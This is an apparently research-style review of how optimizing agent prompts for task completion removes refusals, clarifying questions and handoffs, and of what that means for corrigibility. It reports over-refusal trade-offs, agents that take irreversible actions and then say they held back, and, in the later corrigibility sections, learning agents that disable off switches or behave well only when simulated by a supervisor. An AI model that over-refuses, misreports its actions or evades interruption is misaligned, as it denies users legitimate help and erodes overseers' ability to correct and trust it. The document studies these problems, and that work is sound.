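The objective is a weighted sum of two terms, and *ρ* controls the balance between them. The first term strengthens the instruction's effect on harmful requests, and the second limits its effect on harmless ones. At low values of *ρ*, the model fulfilled under 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. At high values, it behaved much as it had before. Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values, kept the versions that lowered both error rates on one set of requests, and retested them on a separate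 set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 13.81% | 19.59% |
| Whole instruction replaced by optimized numbers | 9.95% | 15.55% |
| Ten unreadable tokens added | 11.00% | 16.00% |
| 26 more readable tokens added | 10.85% | 18.77% |

These are the strongest versions of each kind. The optimized numbers lowered the two rates by 3.86 and 4.04 points, and the unreadable tokens lowered them by 2.81 and 3.59 points. All four reductions were statistically significant. For the readable version, only the fall in harmful replies was significant. A fourth approach, which added optimized numbers to the original sentence, produced no version that lowered both rates.

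So reducing one error does not necessarily increase the other, at least in this model. But the gains are modest, and the intervals around them cover only random variation in the model's replies to the same requests. A different set of requests could give different results. Dherin and colleagues also chose the strongest versions by their results on the final test, which overstates how well those versions perform.

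Readable additions held up worst. Of the 65 that lowered both rates during the search, 31 did so again on the final test, compared with 10 of 11 unreadable ones. If the additions had no effect and the two rates varied independently, about a quarter would lower both by chance, so some of the 31 probably had a real effect. A reviewer could hardly check even the best of them, which begins "Do not respond to a request that involves I'm sorry to learn about". On other benchmarks, no version of the method improved results consistently.

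For comparison, adding an ordinary sentence about declining harmful requests reduced harmful replies by 3.75 points but raised over-refusal by 5.96. A developer editing a prompt by hand is likely to face this trade-off.

### Weighted sums that include refusals

Other recent systems put refusals into a single weighted score. Mukherjee and Tanjim add accuracy to a safety score and subtract a small penalty for tokens. Correct refusals make up half of the safety score, so a 10-point fall in them lowers the total by 5 points. A change that causes this fall can still raise the total if it also raises accuracy by more than 5 points.

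Safety in their system depended on written guidance as well as the score. When they removed a file of safety guidance for the rewriting model but kept optimizing for the same score, safety fell from 0.781 to 0.716. A developer who relies on the score alone may lose protection that a few written instructions would have provided.

Giving weight to over-refusal doesn't help if the term measures something else. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) searched combinations of four safety instructions and three filter settings around a Mistral model. Its score gave a weight of 0.4 each to successful malware requests and successful jailbreaks, and 0.1 each to delay and a measure described as a proxy for over-refusal. The proxy is the share of harmless requests whose replies a classifier flags as harmful. A needless refusal contains nothing harmful,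 so a classifier that works properly wouldn't flag it, and the score would have no term that penalizes refusing everything.

One way to close this gap is to require candidates to meet a minimum standard before comparing them. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does this when selecting training examples for agents. It first drops candidates that fall below set thresholds for usefulness or for avoiding over-refusal, which removes those that merely refuse, and then takes a Pareto front of the rest. The same order would work for selecting prompts.

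A safety score doesn't always count refusals, either. Jiang and colleagues' safety measure checks whether untrusted text in a tool's output influences the agent. *MAGE* (2026) selects prompts by accuracy, length and a safety score. It found that a Pareto front became informative only with five candidates per round, because three were too similar. A developer would need to check what such a system's safety score counts before relying on it to protect deferrals.

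### Deferrals missing from the data

An objective protects only the kinds of deferral that its test cases call for. CAPO's customer-service objective has no term for abstaining or for asking questions, and its chatbot objective has none for handoffs. Limiting one kind of deferral can also shift cases to another kind. An agent optimized to make fewer transfers might refuse to discuss a fraud case instead of transferring it, which would count as an improvement because it lowers the number of transfers.

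*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) shows what can happen when an objective gives no credit for an important case. In its test on programming tasks with details removed, GEPA's prompt told the model to infer the most likely expected behaviour and write code that would tolerate missing arguments. The model still failed, because the tasks didn't specify what the missing arguments were supposed to do. A limit on harmful replies wouldn't have affected that prompt.

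### Errors by the judge

A person or an automated grader has to decide whether each reply was a proper deferral, and an optimizer will optimize toward any mistakes the grader makes. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which blends models instead of rewriting prompts, notes that results on a Pareto front are optimal only according to the models that graded them, and that those models can be biased or gamed.

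Abdulkadir's results probably include refusals that were graded as successful jailbreaks. One filter setting replaced a reply with a standard refusal whenever a classifier put the chance of harm at 50% or more. The same classifier then graded the final replies and counted 90% of jailbreak attempts as successful, down from 98% without the filter. If it used the same 50% cut-off for grading, all of the attempts it counted as successful had ended in a standard refusal. The classifier reads the request along with the reply, so an alarming request may have been enough to produce a high score. Abdulkadir warns that a classifier used as both filter and judge has the same blind spots in both roles. An optimizer using that score would get little credit for refusing.

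Random errors can also lead to broken limits. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the constraint costs that CAPO used to update its multipliers, the airline and telecom prompts each broke at least one limit. With the smaller amount of noise, the telecom agent made 75 transfers per 100 conversations, ten over the limit. The final test revealed these failures because it used accurate costs. If a consistently wrong judge also ran the final test, the failures would go unnoticed. The shop could have an employee grade a sample of the replies, especially those near the line between a proper handoff and a needless one.

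### Limits that hold only on average

A limit on an average doesn't control which cases fail. If 5% of the shop's harmful requests ask for another customer's address, an agent could fulfil all of those, refuse the rest and still meet a 5% limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a similar constraint to training a model's weights. It states that the constraint holds on average, not for each reply, and argues that enforcing it on every reply would make the optimization brittle.

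The shop can set a separate limit for address requests, but it needs enough of them to test. CAPO's chatbot fulfilled none of 128 harmful requests, but its true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 1%, the shop would need 299 test cases without a failure. For a request that arrives once in a thousand tickets, the shop would have to write most of those test cases itself.

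Dong and colleagues say prompt optimization doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. The shop could have its software block any message containing another customer's address and send the case to staff. That check would work regardless of what the optimizer had written in the prompt.

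## Can a prompt teach a model when to defer, or only how often?

A prompt mostly changes how often a model defers. In one test, 72 hand-written system prompts reliably shifted how readily 13 models refused, but did little to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have taught models when to ask clarifying questions by training their weights on requests labelled as clear or ambiguous.

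If an optimized prompt only makes a model defer less often, it removes good deferrals along with needless ones. This matters because the best defence of suppression is that some of the lost refusals and questions were needless.

### Judging better or refusing less

Suppose an agent refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones that sound alarming. After optimization, it refuses 70% of the harmful requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones. Its judgement is unchanged as measured by signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions, even though needless refusals have fallen by almost three-quarters.

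The theory assumes that each request gives the model some impression of harm. Impressions of harmless requests form one bell curve, and impressions of harmful ones form another of the same width, further up the scale. The model refuses whenever the impression passes a certain bar. The distance between the curves is the discriminability, *d*′, and the position of the bar relative to their midpoint is the criterion, *c*. If *H* is the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the rate on harmless ones, then

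$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 20% | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After | 70% | 5.5% | 0.52 | −1.60 | 2.12 | 0.54 |

The curves are as far apart as before. Only the bar has moved up, so the agent refuses less of everything.

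### Seventy-two system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly or refusing anything unsafe. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default for uncertain cases. Each version had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. One vague refusing prompt was "Avoid helping with unsafe requests", and one vague answering prompt was "Respond helpfully and directly when you can". Ten open models responded to the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt.

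The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain.

| What varied | Effect on *d*′ | Effect on *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

All 13 models refused more readily under the refusing prompts, where *c* averaged 0.30, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.55. At a typical *d*′ of 2.36, raising *c* from the first average to the second would lower refusals of harmful requests from about 81% to 73%, and of harmless ones from about 7% to 4%. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve their judgement.

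The prompts had a small effect on judgement. Answering prompts had an average *d*′ of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. At the same threshold for refusing, that gap corresponds to about three more correct refusals and one fewer needless refusal per hundred requests of each kind. Most other differences between prompt families weren't significant, and their direction varied from model to model. The choice of model mattered far more, with *d*′ ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the open models alone.

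The evidence on the newest models is limited because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt in this analysis. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the analysis to the same 28 requests for all 13 models, prompt family still affected *c* more than *d*′.

They also count a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model loses credit when it asks what a suspicious request is for. This may partly explain why prompts that encouraged clarification had a low *d*′ of 2.28. Those prompts raised the share of replies that asked for clarification from 32% to 47%, but that increase doesn't show whether the models asked at the right times.

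### Could a search find better wording?

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote their prompts by hand and ran no optimizer. A small average effect doesn't rule out an unusually good prompt. The effects on *d*′ also varied by model, so a search on one model might find wording that works well for that model. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest judging candidate prompts by *d*′, *c* and the kind of reply each prompt produces, but say that "whether they can be jointly optimized remains an open question".

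The chatbot prompt from Dong and colleagues' CAPO partly answers this question, because CAPO's objective limited both harmful replies and needless refusals. If every harmful request that the chatbot didn't fulfil counts as a refusal, *d*′ rose from 3.21 under the seed prompt to 4.06, while *c* barely changed (−0.67 to −0.63). The calculation adds half a request to each count, as Gupta and Tanwisuth do, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. Better judgement would produce this pattern, but nearly half of the rise in *d*′ comes from one harmful request out of 128. The best readable addition in *The Safety Operator* raised *d*′ by less, about 0.18.

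Prompts can also supply facts that a model lacks. "Ask if the customer has more than one open order" gives the shop's agent a test to apply, whereas "ask less often" only changes how readily it asks. Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit prompts stated conditions, but many of these repeated what safety training already covers, such as refusing to give instructions for causing harm, which may be why the prompts added so little. A rule about the shop's own orders could plausibly raise *d*′ for questions. If it did, an optimizer that deleted the rule would make the agent worse at judging when to ask, as well as making it ask less.

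### Training a model to ask at the right time

The evidence on clarifying questions comes mainly from studies that train models. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a reinforcement-learning method called CIGAsk on questions about financial tables. In one example, a simulated user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table listed two years. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", but the user only restated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly.

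Li and colleagues say that prompted models either ask about every query or ask vaguely. Their example of asking every time is weak evidence, because a fixed template forced the model to ask. In the other prompted set-up, Qwen2.5-7B could choose whether to ask, and it asked more often when the query was clear (41.0%) than when it was ambiguous (32.9%). This result comes from one hand-written prompt on an older model, so it doesn't show what the best prompt could achieve.

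CIGAsk rewards the model for its final answer and adds two further rewards. One measures how useful a question was, using a frozen copy of the model to compare the probability of the correct answer *y*\* with and without the user's reply:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^{*}\mid\text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^{*}\mid\text{without the reply})$$

The other depends on a label that marks each query as ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous query, the model gets 0.30 for asking and loses 0.30 for not asking. On a clear one, it loses 0.30 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. Ignoring any effect on the answer, asking has the higher expected score when the chance that the query is ambiguous is above one-third.

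Li and colleagues removed these rewards in turn. The *d*′ and *c* values in the table are calculated from their figures, with clarifying questions in place of refusals.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, free to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | −0.22 | 0.34 |
| Trained on answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | 1.59 |
| Answers and usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 1.37 |
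| Answers and ambiguity label | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 0.13 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | −0.25 |

The label had the largest effect. With it, the model asked questions much more often and was much better at choosing when to ask. The usefulness reward mainly improved the quality of the questions. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

The model trained on answers alone could put questions to a simulated user, and a good question could have raised its score. It still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries. It never asked before this training, so it had few questions to learn from. An optimizer that learns from logs has the same problem if the agent never asks.

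In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward that needs no ambiguity labels. Their method runs the agent from the same point in a conversation, several times after it asks a question and several times without the question, and takes the difference in average score as the value of asking. A small model learns to predict that value, while the agent learns from the scores of the same runs. The value has to be estimated repeatedly because it changes as the agent gets better at using answers or managing without them.

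On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and fully specified instructions, they report that the trained Qwen3-4B agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Since the overall figure is lower, the agent must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the fully specified instructions, so its *d*′ can be no higher than about 2.05.

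With five prompting methods, the agent chose correctly 65.7% to 71.6% of the time. Better prompting may have helped a little, but an agent can also raise its accuracy on a set with many vague instructions just by asking more often, so these figures don't show whether its judgement improved. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task scores raised the agent's score on a travel-planning benchmark from 26.7 to 42.3 without making it noticeably better at recognizing vague instructions. It chose correctly 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model.

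### Were the lost deferrals needless?

Some of them probably were. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse toxic requests more often can also increase over-refusal. Agents can also ask too many questions, as GPT-5.2 did in *LHAW*. In the test on financial tables, only about 16% of queries were ambiguous. At the rates in the table above, the prompted model would have asked more than six needless questions for every necessary one.

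Asking less can improve results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model to τ-bench that could question the customer on the agent's behalf. Without it, the success rate was 15.4%. Before training, the small model stepped in 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell to 14.9%. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the rate rose to 17.8%. The difference is small, but across five agent models the trained version also did better than a larger untrained one that asked roughly twice as often.

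This is good evidence that many questions are needless, but the model learned to ask less from a reward that gave credit for helpful questions. Deng and colleagues scored each question by how much the reply helped identify what the customer wanted. Helpful questions raised the reward and unhelpful ones could lower it, so training favored keeping the helpful ones.

Even a prompt that only shifts the refusal threshold can be an improvement if needless refusals are common enough. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 alarming-sounding requests, of which 50 are harmful. The first two rows below use the refusal rates from the earlier example, and the third shows a further shift in the threshold with the same *d*′.

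| *c* | Harmful requests refused (of 50) | Harmless requests refused (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 45 | 190 |
| 0.54 | 35 | 52 |
| 1.50 | 17 | 5 |

The first move spares 138 customers a needless refusal, but the agent fulfils 10 more harmful requests. A shop might accept that if the harm is minor, since it gains almost 14 harmless replies for each harmful one. The second move spares only 47 customers and the agent fulfils another 18 harmful requests, so the shop gains fewer than three harmless replies for each harmful one. As this ratio falls, the shop would at some point want to stop reducing refusals.

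A completion score gives the optimizer no reason to stop there, because both moves raise the score. The defence therefore works for a particular prompt if someone has checked which deferrals that prompt removed, but it doesn't justify using the score alone to decide which ones to remove.

### The data that would settle it

The shop's before-and-after test on paired cases would show which deferrals an optimizer removed, and the results would also give *d*′ and *c* for each kind of deferral. If the agent made fewer needless deferrals but no fewer correct ones, *d*′ would rise. If it made fewer of both, the change in *d*′ would show whether it had also become better or worse at judging when to defer.

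*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of this kind, with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask, and the two differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

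The pair score alone doesn't show an agent's threshold for deferring. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. If every failure on a task the agent should do counts as a needless deferral, their *d*′ values are fairly close (1.7 and 1.5) but their criteria differ (0.46 and −0.04). Some of those failures could be ordinary mistakes, which would change both *d*′ and the criterion.

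A test of an optimized prompt should also record what the agent did before it deferred. Liu and colleagues found agents that took an irreversible action and then said they had held back. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. A judge who read only the final message would count that as a proper deferral.

Detecting small changes in judgement requires a large test. At the refusal rates in the worked example, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, chance alone could change *d*′ by almost 0.6 between two independent runs. Detecting a change of 0.2, about the size of the gap between the answering and evidence prompts, would take roughly 1,000 requests of each kind. Testing both prompts on the same requests should reduce that number. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also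 compares gained and lost refusals directly, a check that doesn't depend on bell curves.

CAPO's chatbot run reports refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, but its objective counted both kinds of error, so it can't show what happens when an optimizer scores only completed tasks. No run that scores only completed tasks and reports both rates has been found. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues tested their optimized prompts only on harmful requests, and Shao and colleagues did the same with their coding agents, so neither experiment shows how many needless refusals disappeared. For clarifying questions and handoffs, even the total counts before and after optimization are missing.

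## Does this kind of optimization make a system less corrigible?

Optimizing a prompt for task completion can make an agent less corrigible by giving people fewer chances to step in. It doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to resist being stopped, although a search that scores interrupted runs as failures could favour prompts that make the agent avoid interruption.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require a corrigible agent to do more than let people stop or redirect it. It also must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds new agents. None of these conditions requires an agent to ask before acting. The shop's agent could settle every disputed charge without asking and still stop when an employee tells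 it to. A later model gives a theoretical reason to count asking as part of corrigibility.

### Why an uncertain machine should let people decide

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, *U*. The robot can act at once, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person either approves it or switches the robot off. A person who knows *U* and chooses sensibly approves only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth max(*U*, 0). On average,

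$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every single case. The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The difference is its incentive to leave the decision to the person.

Suppose the shop's agent is considering a refund that is worth +1 with a chance of 0.6 and −2 with a chance of 0.4. Issuing it is worth −0.2 on average, so an agent working alone would do better to do nothing. An employee who can tell the two cases apart would approve the good refund and block the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6. A completion score changes this calculation:

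| | Issue the refund | Ask, and an employee replies | Ask, and nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shop | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Completion score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The employee in this example can only approve or block a refund, unlike a customer whose answer supplies missing information. Because the score counts a bad refund as 0 instead of −2, blocking one doesn't raise the score, and asking scores no higher than acting. If the search runs on old tickets, or if the metric treats every handoff as a failure, asking scores 0 and acting scores 0.6.

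A prompt optimizer also lacks the uncertainty that makes the robot wait, because it treats the metric as definitive. The robot treats the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot loses its incentive to wait if it models the person's decisions as random. If an employee approved half of all refunds at random, proposing this one would be worth −0.1, less than doing nothing. A simulated employee who approved requests at random would give an optimizer the same reason not to ask.

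### When the person can't judge the proposal

The result assumes that the person is informed and rational, and that asking has no downside. If the employee decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, asking about the refund is worth 0.6 − 1.4*e*, which falls below zero once *e* passes about 43%. Asking also stops being worthwhile if the employee's time it takes is worth more than 0.6. In an extreme example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is error-prone, a machine that is certain of their preferences will disable its off switch, so uncertainty about those preferences becomes essential.

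A sensible person can also approve a bad action for lack of information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the risk at 30%, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve. She would step in only if she thought the risk was above 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead. If the two had agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would have known from the question to stop it.

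*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reaches a similar result for a machine with private information. Such a machine sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person it assists is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication can make it defer less.

These exceptions mean that some requests for approval are useless to the shop. If employees approve refunds without looking, a prompt that stops the agent from asking does little harm. But the shop could instead have the agent explain why it is asking. A note that "the delivery address changed an hour ago" gives an employee a reason to check the account that a bare request doesn't.

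### Learning to avoid interruption

The off-switch game covers a single decision, whereas Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied what a machine learns when people interrupt it repeatedly during training. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

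Whether a learner picks up this bias depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table *Q* of estimates and move each one towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, *γ* discounts later rewards and *a*_next is the action that actually followed. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that someone imposes on the robot. Q-learning's estimate for being outside is based on the best action available there, carrying a box, so the shutdowns don't lower it. Sarsa's estimate is based on the action that followed, which was the shutdown half the time. Ignoring discounting, the estimate for going outside would be 1 with Q-learning and 0.5 with Sarsa, compared with 0.6 for sorting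 indoors. Sarsa needs only a small change, replacing the imposed action in its target with one drawn from the robot's own policy. Both guarantees require the robot to keep exploring, so people can't interrupt it every time while it is still learning.

A prompt optimizer works more like black-box policy search, which tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that black-box search favours policies that avoid interruptions that would lower their reward, because it selects policies only by the reward they end up with.

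One experiment tested this on a small grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, but ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy (a form of black-box search) learned to disable it.

In another of their tests, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced one that exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. That agent received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it preferable because it exposed the flaw.

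### How well the analogy fits a prompt search

Choosing prompts by score closely resembles black-box search over policies, except that the search is over prompts. Langlois and Everitt's agents moved around small simulated environments and used no language model, so applying their result to prompts is an inference.

The analogy fails because the agent stops the run itself. No employee interrupts it in the shop's search on old tickets, so no prompt can gain by avoiding interruption. The search penalizes the agent's own decision to stop and ask. Q-learning wouldn't help, because it ignores only interruptions that someone imposes on the agent. If asking is one of the agent's own actions and earns nothing, Q-learning will learn that it is worth nothing. The shop therefore has to change the score, because a different search algorithm would learn the same thing from the current one.

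The comparison is closer if the shop keeps optimizing on live conversations that employees can take over. If the metric counts a takeover as a failure, prompts that lead to fewer takeovers score higher. Takeovers might fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because it tells employees less about what it is doing. The second possibility is a prediction from the theory that the grid experiments didn't test. Unlike the grid agents, a prompt also can't disable the stop button.

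### Paying for an interruption

If a zero for interrupted runs causes the trouble, one remedy is to compensate the agent for them. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person ready to blow up a misbehaving AI, and adjusted the AI's utility function so that it would expect the same utility whether or not the explosives went off. It would then gain nothing by seizing the detonator. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent receives its ordinary utility *U*_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a utility for shutting down, *U*_S, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

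$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a]$$

The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without the interruption. The second cancels the value it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause the interruption either.

The shop could apply indifference to questions, ticket by ticket. In the example with 40 cancellation requests, guessing was right on 6 of the 10 ambiguous ones, so the shop would give 0.6 points for each question on those tickets. That would raise the seed prompt's score from 70% to 85%, the same as the pick-the-latest prompt's. Indifference removes the pressure against asking, but it gives the optimizer no reason to prefer asking.

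Utility indifference has known faults. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula would value this plan at 10. A prompt score has the same fault if it gives every deferral the average score of the tickets the agent attempts. This is arithmetically the same as leaving deferrals out of the average, which rewards deferring every hard ticket.

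The agent also has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in anything it builds. If it writes software to run construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the compensation to whatever the agent expects once it reaches the point where someone might press the button. That agent can still gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

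Later proposals address some of these faults. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that a variant called causal indifference gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that ignore shutdown commands, but no reason to keep people properly informed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above task reward, so the agent can't give up deference for more reward. A prompt optimizer could copy this by comparing candidates on correct deferrals first and using completed tasks only to break ties. On a small dev set, though, a candidate that gets one more deferral right by chance could beat one that solves ten more tickets.

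### Has the model changed, or only its instructions?

A prompt optimizer doesn't change the model's weights, so one could say that the model is as corrigible as before and has only received worse instructions. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) comes close to this view by proposing to train corrigibility into foundation models, which makes it a property of the model itself. The paper doesn't discuss optimized prompts, so extending its view to them is an inference. In practice, the change is also easy to reverse, which supports this view. The shop can get its earlier agent back by restoring the seed prompt, which wouldn't work if the model had been retrained.

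On the other view, the model, its prompt and the optimizer form one system, and that system has learned not to defer. Overman and Bayati (2025) provide the closest support in *The Oversight Game*. They keep a pretrained agent fixed, add a learned layer that decides at each step whether to act or ask, and call the result "a system that learns corrigibility from experience". In their grid test, the system learned to ask near lava and to act alone elsewhere. It finished the task without entering the lava, although the simulated overseer had no information about the goal and only picked random safe moves.

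A layer around a fixed agent can presumably lose corrigibility if it can learn it. This is an inference, and Overman and Bayati's layer is a trained policy, whereas a prompt optimizer can change only text. But text can affect corrigibility too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) reports a method that made language models behave corrigibly when applied through the prompt. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues point out that systems built on language models rely on prompts to align the model's behaviour with its task.

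Which view is right depends partly on what corrigibility means. Carey and Everitt note that Soares and colleagues' definition is partly about an agent's intentions, which an optimizer may leave unchanged. They offer a definition based on behaviour, which is easier to test because it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. To meet it, an agent must shut down when told to, ensure that the person asks for shutdown when needed, and remain safe to shut down at any time.

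An agent that never asks questions could still meet the definition, because it obeys the stop command and the person is judged only by the information available to them. An employee who knows that refunds usually go well, and hears nothing about the one in front of the agent, has no reason to stop it. The definition would therefore miss much of what the shop loses when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati's model captures that loss better, because in it the person can't override an agent that has chosen to act. A support agent that settles tickets in seconds is close to that situation, but a coding agent whose user is watching is not.

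For a deployed agent, behaviour seems the better basis for judging corrigibility, because customers deal with the model and its prompt together. Refusals have also fallen in related systems whose weights stayed fixed. But saying that a system has "learned not to defer" doesn't mean it has learned to resist people. Soares and colleagues worried about agents with an incentive to deceive their programmers or block the shutdown button. Removing a sentence about asking clarifying questions creates no such incentive, and employees can still edit the prompt.

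Counting the optimizer as part of the system matters most when the shop runs it repeatedly. If an employee restores the sentence about asking, the next round of optimization on the same metric can undo the correction without anyone intending it. Soares and colleagues require that people remain able to correct a system as it rewrites itself. To make this correction last, the employee would have to change the metric as well as the prompt.
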